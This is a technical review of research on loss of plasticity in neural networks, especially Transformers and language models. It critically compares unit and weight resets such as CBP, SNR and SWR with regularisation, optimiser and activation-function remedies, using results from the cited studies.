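Removing small activations did less harm to the outputs of the hidden units than to any other activations in the MLP block. Larger models generally tolerated more removal, though the limit varied considerably between tasks. But the method chooses which activations to remove separately for each token, so a unit whose activation is removed for one token may have one of the largest activations for the next. The results therefore show that a model can do without many small activations for any one token, but they don't identify units that it can do without altogether.

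GraMa, a gradient-based score that Liu and colleagues developed for reinforcement learning, is the most promising answer so far. They tested it on an agent whose network uses Swish, another name for SiLU. Resets based on GraMa improved the agent's performance on two simulated walking tasks, while ReDo helped only marginally. However, each method had just four runs per task. They also followed 1,000 units with very low gradient scores through the rest of training, and none of the units' scores rose back above the threshold. This suggests the score can find units that do not recover by themselves. Liu and colleagues leave large Transformers to future work.

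### A quiet unit may hold rare knowledge

GraMa shares a weakness with the activity scores, because a unit that responds to something rare also gets little gradient most of the time. Voita and colleagues examined how common such units are in OPT, a family of language models that use ReLU. In the largest model, with 66 billion parameters, more than 70 per cent of the hidden units in some layers never fired on over 20 million tokens of varied text. These layers were all in the first half of the model.

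Voita and colleagues point out that the silent units might be dead or might respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. A unit that fires on one token in 10 million, independently each time, has a 13.5 per cent chance of staying silent for 20 million tokens. Rare patterns are a plausible explanation because many of the units that did fire were highly specialised. The researchers found 5,351 token detectors, which fired almost only on a few particular tokens and almost every time these appeared. One responded to "weather" with and without a capital letter.

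Other studies have switched off specialised units to see what a model loses. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) fed Llama-2 and other models text in seven languages. They picked the 1 per cent of hidden units whose activity was most concentrated in one or two languages and set their outputs to zero, one language at a time. This harmed the model's predictions mainly in that language. In Llama-2 70B, the French group had 6,082 units, or less than 0.3 per cent of the total. Switching them off lowered GPT-4's average rating of the model's French answers from 4.19 to 2.50 out of 10. When random units were switched off instead, the rating was 4.22.

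Removing the French units also lowered the rating for Spanish from 3.51 to 2.29, so the separation between languages was incomplete. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) supports the main result with a different detection method, and removing random units again made no difference. But *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied Tang and colleagues' method to programming languages and, for some of them, found no units whose removal mainly hurt that language. Some knowledge may therefore be spread too widely for the loss of a few units to matter.

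Predictions of rare words also depend heavily on a small share of units. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, replaced the output of each unit in the last MLP block of a language model with its average and measured how the predictions of rare words changed. In Pythia-410M, 1.7 per cent of the units had an exceptionally large influence, while 87.4 per cent had almost none. Resetting a unit in that layer would therefore usually do little harm to these predictions, but could occasionally do a lot.

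None of these studies reset a unit or trained the model further, so they show how much harm a bad choice would do, but not how often CBP would make one. A rough calculation suggests that CBP could often choose badly when the data change. In the Zyphra rotation, a language returns only after seven others, or about 67,000 training steps. A silent unit's utility fades long before that. At a replacement rate of 0.00001, CBP would make enough resets in those steps to replace two thirds of a layer. It starts with the units that have the lowest utility, so those that served only the absent language would be among the first it reset. Ordinary training on the other languages would also overwrite some of what these units had learned, but a reset erases all of it.

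The most direct measurement of forgetting comes from a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks Trained with Continual Backpropagation* (Jučas, 2025), which trained small networks, with three layers of 400 units, on 2,500 permutations of MNIST digits. After the first 100 tasks, every hundredth task repeated the first one. Networks trained with CBP forgot more than those trained with plain gradient descent, Adam, L2 regularisation or shrink and perturb. Their retention of the first task had not improved after 25 repetitions, but it did improve in networks trained with plain gradient descent or Adam. Permuted digits are a harsh test because a unit that is useful for one permutation is of little use for the next, whereas language tasks have much more in common.

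Jučas found that a lower replacement rate and several milder resets reduced forgetting. Redrawing a random half of a chosen unit's weights fully preserved plasticity and slightly reduced forgetting of the first 40 tasks, but it didn't help with the repeated task. Lowering $\eta$, which controls how slowly the utility changes, also improved retention of the repeated task. Jučas says this is because a lower $\eta$ gives past utility more influence, but in CBP's formula a lower $\eta$ gives past utility less influence. The result therefore doesn't show that a longer memory in the utility score would prevent forgetting.

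Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues instead suggest computing utility on examples from earlier tasks as well as the current one, and continuing to train on some of the old examples. For a language model, this would mean keeping a varied sample of the original text. Doing so would protect the units that handle French while the model learns Chinese, but only for patterns in the sample.

The problem is smaller when the training data are a fixed mixture. Self-normalised resets wait longer for units that fire rarely. With $\eta$ set to 0.01, a unit that normally fires once in 10 million tokens would be reset only after about 46 million tokens without firing. The Zyphra models were trained on half a million tokens per step, so this would take only about 90 steps. With a smooth activation function, though, one would first have to decide what counts as firing.

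### Starting a new unit in a running optimiser

CBP clears Adam's running averages for a newly reset unit, but this is not quite enough. Adam normally corrects for averages that have only just started, using a count of the steps since training began. If the new unit inherits the old count, the correction is missing. For a steady gradient, its $k$-th step is then

$$\frac{1-\beta_1^{\,k}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,k}}}$$

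times the normal size, where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the fractions of the two averages that Adam keeps at each step. With the usual values of 0.9 and 0.999, the first step is 3.2 times too large and the tenth 6.5 times. Giving each unit its own step count solves the problem. It is also much smaller with the values Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used for the Zyphra models, 0.9 and 0.95, where no step would be more than about 10 per cent too large.

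A falling learning rate is harder to deal with. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. Suppose a new unit's outgoing weights must grow from zero to 0.02 before it contributes as much as its neighbours. This takes at least 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, and at least 2,000 at 0.00001. With a maturity threshold of 100 steps, the unit at the lower rate would lose its protection when its outgoing weights were at most 0.001, a twentieth of the target. Its utility would still be very low, so CBP would probably reset it again.

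Developers commonly lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, so units reset then would mostly have no time to learn. It would make sense to lengthen the maturity threshold as the learning rate falls, and to stop resetting before it gets very low. The published experiments largely avoid this problem. The Zyphra team kept the learning rate constant between warm-ups and restarted the optimiser for each language. In the 2025 image study, the rate fell to zero within each task and started again with the next. Both procedures require knowing when the task changes.

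### The cost of finding good settings

Running CBP on a large model takes little extra computation. At each step, adding up the sizes of the outgoing weights takes about one operation per weight, while training takes about six operations per weight for every token, or three million per weight if the step covers half a million tokens. Choosing the replacement rate and the maturity threshold takes much more computation than running CBP.

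Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 hidden units in Llama-2 7B. At a replacement rate of 0.00001, CBP would reset three or four of them per step. Over 500,000 steps, this comes to about 1.76 million resets, or an average of five per unit. That average depends only on the replacement rate and the number of steps, so it would be the same in a larger model.

It's hard to say whether five resets per unit would be too many. On Online Permuted MNIST, where each step uses one picture, the same replacement rate resets a unit about once per 100,000 pictures on average. In a Transformer trained on half a million tokens per step, it resets a unit about once per 50 billion tokens. Nobody has established whether a rate that works on Online Permuted MNIST should stay the same per step, per example or per task in a Transformer.

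The table shows the best settings that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found for CBP in 2025. These suggest that CBP settings do not carry over easily. The first four rows are for fully connected networks trained on permuted MNIST with plain gradient descent.

| Network | Replacement rate | Maturity threshold (steps) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 units per layer | 0.0001 | 500 |
| 100 units per layer, layer normalisation | 0.01 | 1 |
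| 10 units per layer | 0.001 | 5 |
| 10 units per layer, layer normalisation | 0.00001 | 1 |
| Image Transformer | 0.0000001 | 10,000 |

The replacement rates differ by a factor of up to 100,000. Some of this spread may mean little, because CBP did not preserve plasticity well in either network with layer normalisation, and which of several poor settings does best can be arbitrary. Still, the image Transformer's rate was so low that a layer of 1,536 units had only about 80 resets in about 525,000 training steps, so most units were never reset.

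For each of the fully connected networks, the researchers tried 30 combinations of the two settings, with ten runs each. Doing the same for a language model would take an enormous amount of compute, because each tuning run has to last until plasticity loss appears. For a model with one billion parameters, that is about 1.8 trillion tokens according to the Zyphra formula. Running each of the 30 combinations just once would take about 54 trillion tokens.

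Tuning on the smallest Zyphra model would take less than a thousandth of the compute, because it has far fewer weights and started to decline after only 30 billion tokens. A developer could also start every trial from the same copy of a large model, saved late in training after its plasticity has declined, and see which settings restore it. This would avoid most of the training, but it would test only whether resets can repair the damage, not whether they prevent it. A method that needs less tuning would be better still. Self-normalised resets were stable across a wide range of settings in Farias and Jozefiak's small networks, but no one has yet checked that range in a large language model.

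## What happened when resets were tried on Transformers?

In 2025, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compared selective weight reinitialisation (SWR), which can also reset weights in attention layers, with CBP and ReDo. They tested the methods first on small fully connected networks and then on an image Transformer.

### Resetting weights instead of units

Every $\tau$ training steps, SWR scores the weights in each matrix and replaces some of the low-scoring ones. The researchers tried two versions of each part. The score is either the weight's size, $|w|$, or the gradient-based score $|w \cdot \partial J/\partial w|$. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.002 scores higher by size than a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 0.3, but lower by the gradient-based score (0.001 against 0.003). SWR then selects either a fixed share of the weights or every weight whose score is at most $k$ times the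 layer's average. The new value is either a random draw from the starting distribution or that distribution's mean, which is usually zero.

The first test used 1,000 permutations of the MNIST digits and a network with three hidden layers of 100 ReLU units. With the gradient-based score and random new values, SWR kept accuracy steady. When the new value was the mean instead, accuracy fell from task to task. Scoring weights by size helped little or not at all.

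Dead units may explain why random values worked and zeros did not. The incoming and outgoing weights of a dead ReLU unit get no gradient, so they all score exactly zero and the threshold version of SWR selects the whole unit. Random values can make the unit active again, but a unit whose weights are all zero still outputs zero and gets no gradient. When SWR resets a dead unit to random values, it does almost the same thing as CBP, except that it doesn't start the outgoing weights at zero.

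SWR estimates the gradient from a single batch, so it can also erase a healthy unit that happens to be silent on that batch. The batches here had 30 pictures, and a unit that fires on one picture in a hundred would be silent on an entire batch about 74 per cent of the time. The best setting for $\tau$ was 2,048 steps, or roughly once per task, which left the network plenty of time to recover from such mistakes.

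Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues then compared SWR, CBP and ReDo in four networks, with 100 or 10 units per layer and with or without layer normalisation. SWR maintained plasticity in all four. Without normalisation, CBP and ReDo also maintained it in the 100-unit network, but in the 10-unit network their accuracy dropped over the first few tasks and then levelled off. With normalisation, CBP lost plasticity and ReDo did worse than SWR in the 100-unit network, and both declined steeply in the 10-unit network. Tuning can't explain the difference, because even the worst SWR settings in the search beat the other two methods in the networks with normalisation.

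All three methods eliminated dead units in all four networks, so dead units can't explain the failures either. In the normalised networks trained with CBP, the weights grew and the gradients shrank, which fits the explanation that growing weights lower the effective learning rate.

SWR had a smaller advantage over simpler remedies, matching or beating L2 regularisation in three of the four networks. When the researchers switched the 100-unit network to AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, all three reset methods performed equally well and beat L2. But they tested AdamW only without layer normalisation, and language models are usually trained with both.

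### An image Transformer that keeps adding classes

The Transformer had 14.3 million parameters and learned CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks. Each task added five classes, kept the pictures from all earlier tasks, and lasted 100 passes through the data. The researchers compared the Transformer's accuracy on unseen pictures with that of a network trained from scratch on the same classes.

By the last task, the Transformer was almost 10 per cent behind the fresh network. The scales $\gamma$ in its layer normalisation had become very small. The researchers had applied L2 regularisation to every parameter, and this pulls $\gamma$ towards zero. A small $\gamma$ weakens both the layer's output and the gradient that passes back through it. They therefore rewrote the operation as

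$$y_i = (1+\gamma_i)\,\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma+\varepsilon} + \beta_i$$

so that regularisation pulls the total scale towards 1 instead. This reduced the gap to 4 per cent. Exempting $\gamma$ from regularisation, as developers commonly do, also stopped the scales from shrinking and improved accuracy, though the rewritten version did best.

Developers also usually weaken regularisation as the learning rate falls, but in this experiment that made the model overfit the earliest classes. Doing this and exempting $\gamma$ from regularisation, as is also usual, gave results more than 10 per cent worse than the researchers' own choice. These details of regularisation changed the result more than any reset method did.

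With ordinary layer normalisation, neither SWR nor the unit resets narrowed the gap to a fresh network. With the rewritten layer normalisation, CBP, ReDo and SWR performed similarly for 19 tasks. On the last task, training broke down in three of 20 runs with ReDo, two with CBP and one without resets. It never broke down with SWR or shrink and perturb. SWR reduced the gap to the fresh network but didn't close it. Shrink and perturb did not prevent the loss of plasticity.

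Three, two and one failures in 20 runs are too few to show that resetting units makes training less stable. The immediate cause was that some weights, mostly in the query and key matrices of deep layers, became too small to represent as 32-bit numbers. The researchers suggest using 64-bit numbers, which doubles the memory needed, or keeping such weights above a tiny minimum.

CBP and ReDo could not reset the query and key weights. But with CBP, some weights in the MLP blocks also shrank exponentially, even though CBP could reset units there. CBP reset very few units at its chosen replacement rate, so this was a weak test of what more frequent resets would do.

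### Two hundred tasks in a larger model

In March 2026, Caihao Sun and colleagues published *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning*, which tests CBP in a model about six times larger. The model, ViT-B/16, is a standard image Transformer with 12 layers and about 86 million parameters. They trained it on 200 tasks of five CIFAR-100 classes each, so classes had to recur. Its average accuracy across tasks was 59.0 per cent, which they report as 14.9 per cent below that of a model restarted from random weights for every task.

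The damage was greatest in the deeper layers, where the effective rank of the features collapsed and the weights grew fastest. Yet the model did better when the researchers froze the first 11 layers and kept training only the last than when they let all 12 learn. The early layers looked relatively healthy, but changing them continually seems to have harmed the model as a whole. Measuring damage layer by layer may therefore be a poor way to decide where to apply a remedy.

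The researchers tried five settings of CBP, all confined to MLP blocks, and found only marginal gains:

| Setting | Replacement rate | Maturity threshold (steps) | Layers |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.000008 | 400 | All |
| 2 | 0.00001 | 500 | First only |
| 3 | 0.000003 | 1,200 | First only |
| 4 | 0.000005 | 600 | All |
| 5 | 0.0000008 | 1,200 | All |

Two of the settings reset units only in the first layer, where there was least damage to repair. The replacement rates were 8 to 100 times higher than the rate that worked best in the smaller Transformer, and the maturity thresholds were 8 to 25 times shorter. So although these settings failed, a gentler one might have done better. Sun and colleagues give a different explanation, that replacing individual units cannot restore a network in which attention and MLP blocks depend on each other, but they did not test this separately.

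Two optimisers did better than CBP. TRAC, which Muppidi, Zhang and Yang developed for reinforcement learning, continually adjusts the size of the training steps. In the 200-task experiment, it limited the growth of the weights and kept the effective rank higher in both shallow and deep layers. Sun and colleagues' own optimiser, ARROW, also changes the direction of each step:

$$\Delta\theta = -s\,(\alpha I + \beta C)^{-1} g, \qquad C = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=t-W+1}^{t} g_i g_i^\top$$

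Here $g$ is the current gradient, $s$ is the step size, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $C$ records the directions in which the last $W$ gradients were largest. If $C$ has eigenvalue $\lambda$ in some direction, ARROW multiplies the gradient in that direction by $1/(\alpha+\beta\lambda)$. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.001 and $\beta$ to 0.9, so a direction with $\lambda = 0.1$ gets a factor of about 11, while one in which recent gradients had no component gets a factor of 1,000. This gives directions with small recent gradients a much larger share of each update. ARROW acts only on the attention blocks, and it worked best when the researchers applied it to the last one alone.

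The table compares all these methods on shorter sequences of tasks, from CIFAR-100 and from ImageNet-R, a collection of sketches, cartoons and other artistic images. It gives each method's average accuracy across tasks, in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 25 tasks | ImageNet-R, 20 tasks | 40 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No remedy | 57.2 | 66.5 | 70.9 | 28.2 | 36.9 | 40.6 |
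| CBP | 57.4 | 66.2 | 67.1 | 27.3 | 36.4 | 42.0 |
| TRAC | 63.6 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 28.0 | 37.2 | 41.1 |
| ARROW | 64.2 | 73.5 | 73.9 | 37.2 | 37.6 | 43.4 |

CBP made little difference in most columns and did clearly worse than no remedy on 25 tasks. TRAC gained more than six points on the two shortest CIFAR-100 sequences but almost nothing on ImageNet-R. ARROW scored highest in every column, though on ImageNet-R it beat no remedy by nine points with 20 tasks and by less than one with 40. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs for these figures, so it's hard to know how much of this unevenness is due to chance.

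An average over tasks also doesn't separate better initial learning from slower loss of plasticity. An optimiser that learns better from the first task raises the average, even if the model then loses plasticity just as fast. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may be unfair when methods start from different levels. ARROW's lead over TRAC on CIFAR-100 grew in later tasks, which is better evidence in its favour.

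### Resets combined with regularisation

The results most favourable to resets come from Farias and Jozefiak, who tested self-normalised resets (SNR) on two Transformers. The smaller was a language model with one layer, two attention heads, 256 ReLU units and about 20,000 weights outside its token table. The researchers trained it on 32,768 tokens of Shakespeare's *The Tempest*. For each of 500 tasks, they shuffled the vocabulary, so that each token was replaced by the same other token wherever it occurred, and trained the model for 100 passes over the resulting text.

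The larger one was an image Transformer with 12 layers and about 5.3 million parameters. It was trained on 500 pairs of classes from Continual ImageNet, with ten passes through the images for each pair. The table shows both models' results on their training data, averaged over the last 50 tasks. A lower loss is better.

| Method | Shuffled Shakespeare, loss | Continual ImageNet, accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
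| No remedy | 3.01 | 64.3 |
| SNR | 3.02 | 65.5 |
| CBP | 2.94 | 70.4 |
| ReDo | 2.81 | 63.8 |
| L2 regularisation | 0.31 | 81.4 |
| L2 towards the initial weights | 1.53 | 92.0 |
| SNR and L2 | 0.26 | 87.3 |
| L2 on attention only | 0.11 | not reported |
| SNR, with L2 on attention only | 0.09 | 93.4 |

By themselves, the resets did little for either model. SNR had performed best in the comparisons on fully connected and convolutional networks, but on Shakespeare it did no better than using no remedy. The attention weights kept growing, and the heads concentrated on fewer and fewer tokens. L2 regularisation could stop this, unlike resets in the MLP blocks.

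With L2 alone, some of the language model's ReLU units still died. Adding SNR removed almost all dead units and lowered the loss from 0.31 to 0.26. In the image Transformer, adding SNR to L2 raised accuracy by about six points. This is the clearest evidence that resets can help a Transformer, since the two versions differed only in whether they used SNR.

It is harder to tell how much SNR contributed to the best combination, SNR with L2 on attention only. On Shakespeare, L2 on attention achieved a loss of 0.11 without resets. Adding SNR lowered it to 0.09, a small improvement compared with the variation between runs. On Continual ImageNet, the researchers did not report L2 on attention by itself, so SNR may have contributed much or little to the combination's 93.4 per cent. That score was only 1.4 points higher than the score from pulling all weights towards their initial values.

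Farias and Jozefiak also tested a language model with 16 times as many weights on a larger dataset. Under L2, 32.9 per cent of its units were inactive at any step, compared with 0.06 per cent in the original model. SNR reduced the inactive share to almost nothing and lowered the loss on the last 50 tasks from 0.41 to 0.33. The researchers suggest that resets could be critical in large language models. But each figure is an average of only four runs, and the results varied considerably.

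With a model 256 times the original size, or 5.1 million weights, the researchers could run only 50 tasks. SNR lowered the average loss from 0.468 to 0.458, which was more than the variation between runs but small in practice. The shorter sequence of tasks also gave plasticity loss less time to develop. It is unclear how well shuffled vocabularies represent new text, because the order and grammar of the words never change, and a model could in principle solve each task just by relearning which token stands for which word. All the results in the table also measure fit to the training data, so they don't show whether resets help a Transformer generalise.

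### A single reset before fine-tuning

Resets might also prepare a pretrained model for one new task. In *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning*, Coetzer, Schreuder and Bosman (2026) took image networks pretrained on ImageNet, reset the smallest 5, 10 or 25 per cent of their weights once, and then fine-tuned the networks. They tried four kinds of new value for the reset weights. The largest network was ViT-B/16, with 86.6 million parameters. The new tasks were to recognise textures, brain tumours in medical scans, and kinds of fruit.

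The best reset setting for each dataset raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 71.6 to 71.8 per cent on textures, from 97.7 to 98.0 on scans and from 89.9 to 90.7 on fruit. Training time changed little in most cases. The researchers compared the best of 12 reset settings with a single baseline, so some setting would probably have come out ahead by chance, and they did not correct their significance tests for this. They report the texture result as significant (p = 0.045), but the gain was less than a fifth of the standard deviation across their ten runs.

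Coetzer and colleagues chose to reset small weights because they believed these produce negligible gradients and so become inactive. That reasoning is doubtful, because even a weight of zero can have a large gradient. They also did not show that the pretrained networks had lost plasticity, so the small gains may have another cause.

Resetting weights to the mean of the pretrained weights, sometimes with a little noise, worked best. Large random values consistently made the models worse. SWR on permuted digits had almost the opposite result, with random draws preserving plasticity and the mean failing to do so. The difference makes sense if resets mostly revived dead units in the digits experiment but mostly replaced weights that were already close to zero in the Transformers. Replacing a small weight with a similar small value preserves most of what a model learned in pretraining, but it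 also resets very little.

### Why do the trials disagree?

Much of the disagreement depends on how else the weights were controlled. Without regularisation, resets in the MLP blocks barely helped Farias and Jozefiak's Transformers, because the attention weights kept growing. Once L2 regularisation limited that growth, resets brought a further benefit. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used L2 from the start on their CIFAR-100 Transformer, but in a form that crippled its layer normalisation, and resets helped only after they fixed this. Resets seem to work in a Transformer when added to regularisation, not when used instead of it.

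The activation function probably matters too. The Shakespeare model used ReLU units, which can die completely, and SNR is designed to detect this kind of inactivity. The CIFAR-100 Transformer used GELU units, which still get some gradient when they are nearly inactive, so CBP and ReDo may have had less to repair.

It is less clear which parts of the model a reset should target. Sun and colleagues found the worst damage in the MLP blocks and, within attention, the most instability in the value weights. But *FIRE*, a Substack article about a reset-like method of that name, reports that the method worked better on the query and key matrices and could do harm when applied to the value matrices or MLP blocks. FIRE makes a matrix closer to orthogonal, which evens out how strongly it responds in different directions. Because it doesn't draw new random weights, it is only loosely comparable to CBP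 or SWR.

The trials also measured different things. Farias and Jozefiak measured how well the models fitted their training data, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured accuracy on unseen pictures. Sun and colleagues averaged accuracy over all tasks, while Coetzer and colleagues had only one new task. A reset that restores the ability to memorise could improve the fit to training data without affecting the other measures.

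### How large were the models?

Cho and colleagues used the largest models in any of this work. Their method combines resetting low-ranked parameters with averaging weights. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), their language models had more than a billion parameters, but they used only eight tasks. That is too few to show whether resets would keep such a model plastic over a long run, and one could not tell from a gain with the combined method alone how much the resets contributed.

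The largest model tested on a long sequence of tasks is ViT-B/16, with about 86 million parameters, where CBP brought only marginal gains over 200 tasks. The *FIRE* article mentions a language model of about 100 million parameters, again with a method that does not redraw weights at random. The Zyphra language models, with up to 314 million parameters, would be an obvious place to test resets. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that SWR or added noise might repair the collapsed and lazy attention heads in these models, but leave the question open.

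## What keeps a network trainable without resets?

In the Transformers that Farias and Jozefiak trained, L2 regularisation helped far more than resets did. Regularisation acts on every weight, so it works in attention layers and doesn't need a score to decide which units are useless. The same is true of several other remedies, including TRAC and ARROW, the optimisers that outperformed CBP in an image Transformer.

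### Stronger weight decay

Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which follows each gradient step with a separate step that shrinks the weights:

$$\theta' = \theta_t - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta' - \alpha\lambda\,\theta_t$$

Here $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ are Adam's running averages and $\lambda$ is the decay strength. With ordinary L2 regularisation, the pull towards zero is part of the gradient, so Adam divides it by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, and weights with large gradients shrink less. AdamW shrinks every weight by the same fraction, $\alpha\lambda$.

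The usual value of $\lambda$ is 0.1. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* tests whether this is the best value for a model that will later learn something else. The researchers pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models, with roughly 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, at different values of $\lambda$, then fine-tuned each model on several tasks, including six sets of reasoning problems. On the reasoning problems, $\lambda = 1.0$ gave the best results after pretraining on 20 tokens per parameter, and $\lambda = 0.3$ gave the best results after 140.

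In the shorter runs, moderately strong decay also lowered the pretraining loss, so some models may have done better after fine-tuning just because they were better to begin with. The longer runs are more convincing because both models with stronger decay did better after fine-tuning despite a higher pretraining loss, which rose from 2.609 at a decay of 0.1 to 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. Before fine-tuning, however, scores on general language benchmarks fell as decay increased, from 61 per cent at 0.1 to 60 per cent at 0.3 and 56 per cent at 1.0.

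A rough calculation suggests why a weight decay of 0.1 may be too weak. The OLMo-2 runs had a peak learning rate of 0.0004, so a decay of 0.1 removed 0.004 per cent of each weight per step. At that rate, an unused weight takes 25,000 steps to shrink to about 37 per cent of its size, but the shorter run lasted only about 14,000 steps. With a decay of 1.0, the same shrinkage takes 2,500 steps.

Stronger decay also made attention simpler. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the product of the query and key matrices in the OLMo-2 model. Falling rank is a suspected cause of plasticity loss, but here it accompanied better learning. The researchers suggest that simpler attention patterns may be more widely useful, but acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

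Weight decay is the easiest of these remedies to use in a large Transformer, since developers already use it and making it stronger takes no extra computation. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues list it among the possible remedies for their Zyphra models. But the experiments on stronger decay cover one round of fine-tuning, not a long series of tasks. The best weight decay value also fell as pretraining got longer, and Llama-3-8B, trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, is far outside the range tested.

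### A pull towards the initial weights

Shrinking a dead ReLU unit's weights and bias towards zero doesn't revive it. Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, instead pull the weights towards their starting values $\theta_0$. Their method, L2 Init, minimises

$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

which changes the training step to

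$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\nabla J(\theta) - 2\alpha\lambda\,(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Under L2 Init, a weight that gets no gradient from the task drifts back to its starting value. Suppose a dead unit has two inputs between 0 and 1, weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and a bias of −6. If the weights started at 0.4 and 0.3 and the bias at 0, the unit can fire again once all three have moved about 87 per cent of the way back. L2 Init therefore works like a slow reset of unused weights, without having to score them.

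Kumar and colleagues compared L2 Init with CBP, ReDo and other remedies on five image benchmarks, using small networks. It was among the three best methods on every benchmark and matched or beat CBP on four.

They also tried pulling the weights towards a new random draw at every step, which worked much worse than pulling them towards their fixed starting values. Because the random draws average to zero, this variant is close to L2 regularisation with added noise. The result counts against Dohare and colleagues' claim that sustained learning requires a random component, although L2 Init's starting weights are themselves random.

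The results for Transformers are mixed. In Farias and Jozefiak's experiments, this pull did better than L2 regularisation on images but worse on shuffled Shakespeare.

For a pretrained language model, it's also unclear which weights should count as the starting point. Pulling the weights towards their original random values would slowly erase any knowledge that the new data don't use, including rare facts. Using the pretrained values instead would protect that knowledge but also preserve whatever damage pretraining had done.

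### Holding the weights at a fixed size

In a network with normalisation layers, growing weights lower the effective learning rate. Lyle and colleagues developed a method called normalise-and-project (NaP) to prevent this. It adds layer normalisation before every non-linearity and regularly rescales each weight matrix to its initial norm $\rho_l$:

$$W_l \leftarrow \rho_l\,\frac{W_l}{\|W_l\|}$$

The effective learning rate then changes only when the developer changes $\alpha$. In one game-playing agent, rescaling every 1,000 steps worked almost as well as rescaling after every step.

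Lyle and colleagues trained a Rainbow agent on ten Atari games in turn, for 20 million frames each, and then repeated the sequence. On the second visit to each game, the agent with NaP learned about as well as a fresh network, while agents without NaP did much worse, even when they used layer normalisation. The researchers restarted the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule whenever the game changed, which required knowing when that happened.

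The experiments with these agents also showed that weight growth can be useful. With NaP and a constant learning rate, Rainbow often did worse than an ordinary agent, and in some games it barely improved. In the ordinary agent, weight growth had been gradually lowering the effective learning rate. When Lyle and colleagues lowered the rate deliberately instead, NaP outperformed the ordinary agent. But a learner that never stops training has no final step at which such a schedule can end, so it would need some other way to decide when to lower the learning rate and when to raise it again.

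NaP has been tested once at a moderately large scale, on a Transformer with 400 million parameters trained on web text. The model with NaP predicted 45.7 per cent of tokens correctly, compared with 44.8 per cent for the ordinary model. The data didn't change during training, so this shows only that NaP did no harm to normal training. A developer would also have to build NaP in from the start, because $W_{\text{in}}$ feeds directly into the non-linearity in a standard MLP block, and rescaling $W_{\text{in}}$ in a finished model would change the output.

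Oh, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling*, propose a gentler version. At each step, they multiply a layer's weights by

$$c_l = \frac{\lambda\,\|W_l^{\text{init}}\| + (1-\lambda)\,\|W_l\|}{\|W_l\|}$$

If a layer's norm has doubled from 10 to 20 and $\lambda$ is 0.01, then $c_l$ is 0.995. The method adjusts the biases to match, so that all the network's outputs shrink by the same factor and its classifications stay the same. (Oh and colleagues abbreviate the method to SWR, but it has nothing to do with selective weight reinitialisation.)

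In warm-start experiments, the method performed about as well as the alternatives or better in both small and large image networks. L2 regularisation and L2 Init helped most of the small networks but not the largest, VGG-16. The method's guarantee that classifications stay the same depends on activation functions such as ReLU, for which doubling the input doubles the output. GELU and SwiGLU don't have this property, and scaling down query and key weights spreads attention more evenly. The method could therefore still limit weight growth in a language model, but it would slightly change the model's predictions.

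### Limiting how far a layer stretches its input

A weight matrix can have a normal overall size and still stretch some inputs much more than others. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_1(W)$, is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Lewandowski, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization*, add a penalty that keeps this factor close to 1:

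$$\sum_l \Big[\big(\sigma_1(W_l)^2-1\big)^2 + \|b_l\|^4\Big]$$

A matrix with a largest singular value of 1.1 adds only 0.04 to the penalty, while one with a value of 3 adds 64. The penalty doesn't depend on the other directions, so the weights can still change a lot. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that if one direction dominates, different examples produce nearly the same update, and the network can no longer learn to treat them differently. They also suggest that L2 Init may keep weights too close to their initial values.

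Tests of the penalty used an 18-layer ResNet and an image Transformer, with new classes, swapped labels and scrambled pixels. The penalty was consistently among the best methods, while the others varied much more from one kind of change to another. Its results also depended less on the strength chosen. The Transformer results measure accuracy on new images. The Transformer could not memorise random labels, so that test of trainability covered only the ResNet.

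Spectral regularisation also did well against resets in reinforcement learning. Lewandowski and colleagues trained simulated robots with 16 updates for every step of experience, which usually causes severe plasticity loss. The penalty roughly matched periodic resets of the whole network when the agent could keep all its past experience, and did better when the agent's memory held only 250,000 steps. This makes sense because an agent has to relearn from stored experience after a full reset.

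Spectral regularisation suits large Transformers because it works on any weight matrix, including those in attention, and takes little computation. Multiplying a vector once by $W$ and once by $W^\top$ at each step estimates $\sigma_1$ well enough. But Lewandowski and colleagues did not test it on language models.

### Activation functions that keep a slope

An activation function that stays responsive to negative inputs may prevent units from dying or fading in the first place. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* proposes a function called Smooth-Leaky:

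$$f(x) = s\,x + (1-s)\,x\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{c\,x}{p}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $c$ and $p$ set how sharply the slope changes around zero. The slope is about 1 for large positive inputs and about $s$ for large negative ones. With $s = 0.7$, a unit at $x=-3$ has a slope of roughly 0.7, while GELU is almost flat there. A randomised version draws a new $s$ from a fixed range on each pass during training.

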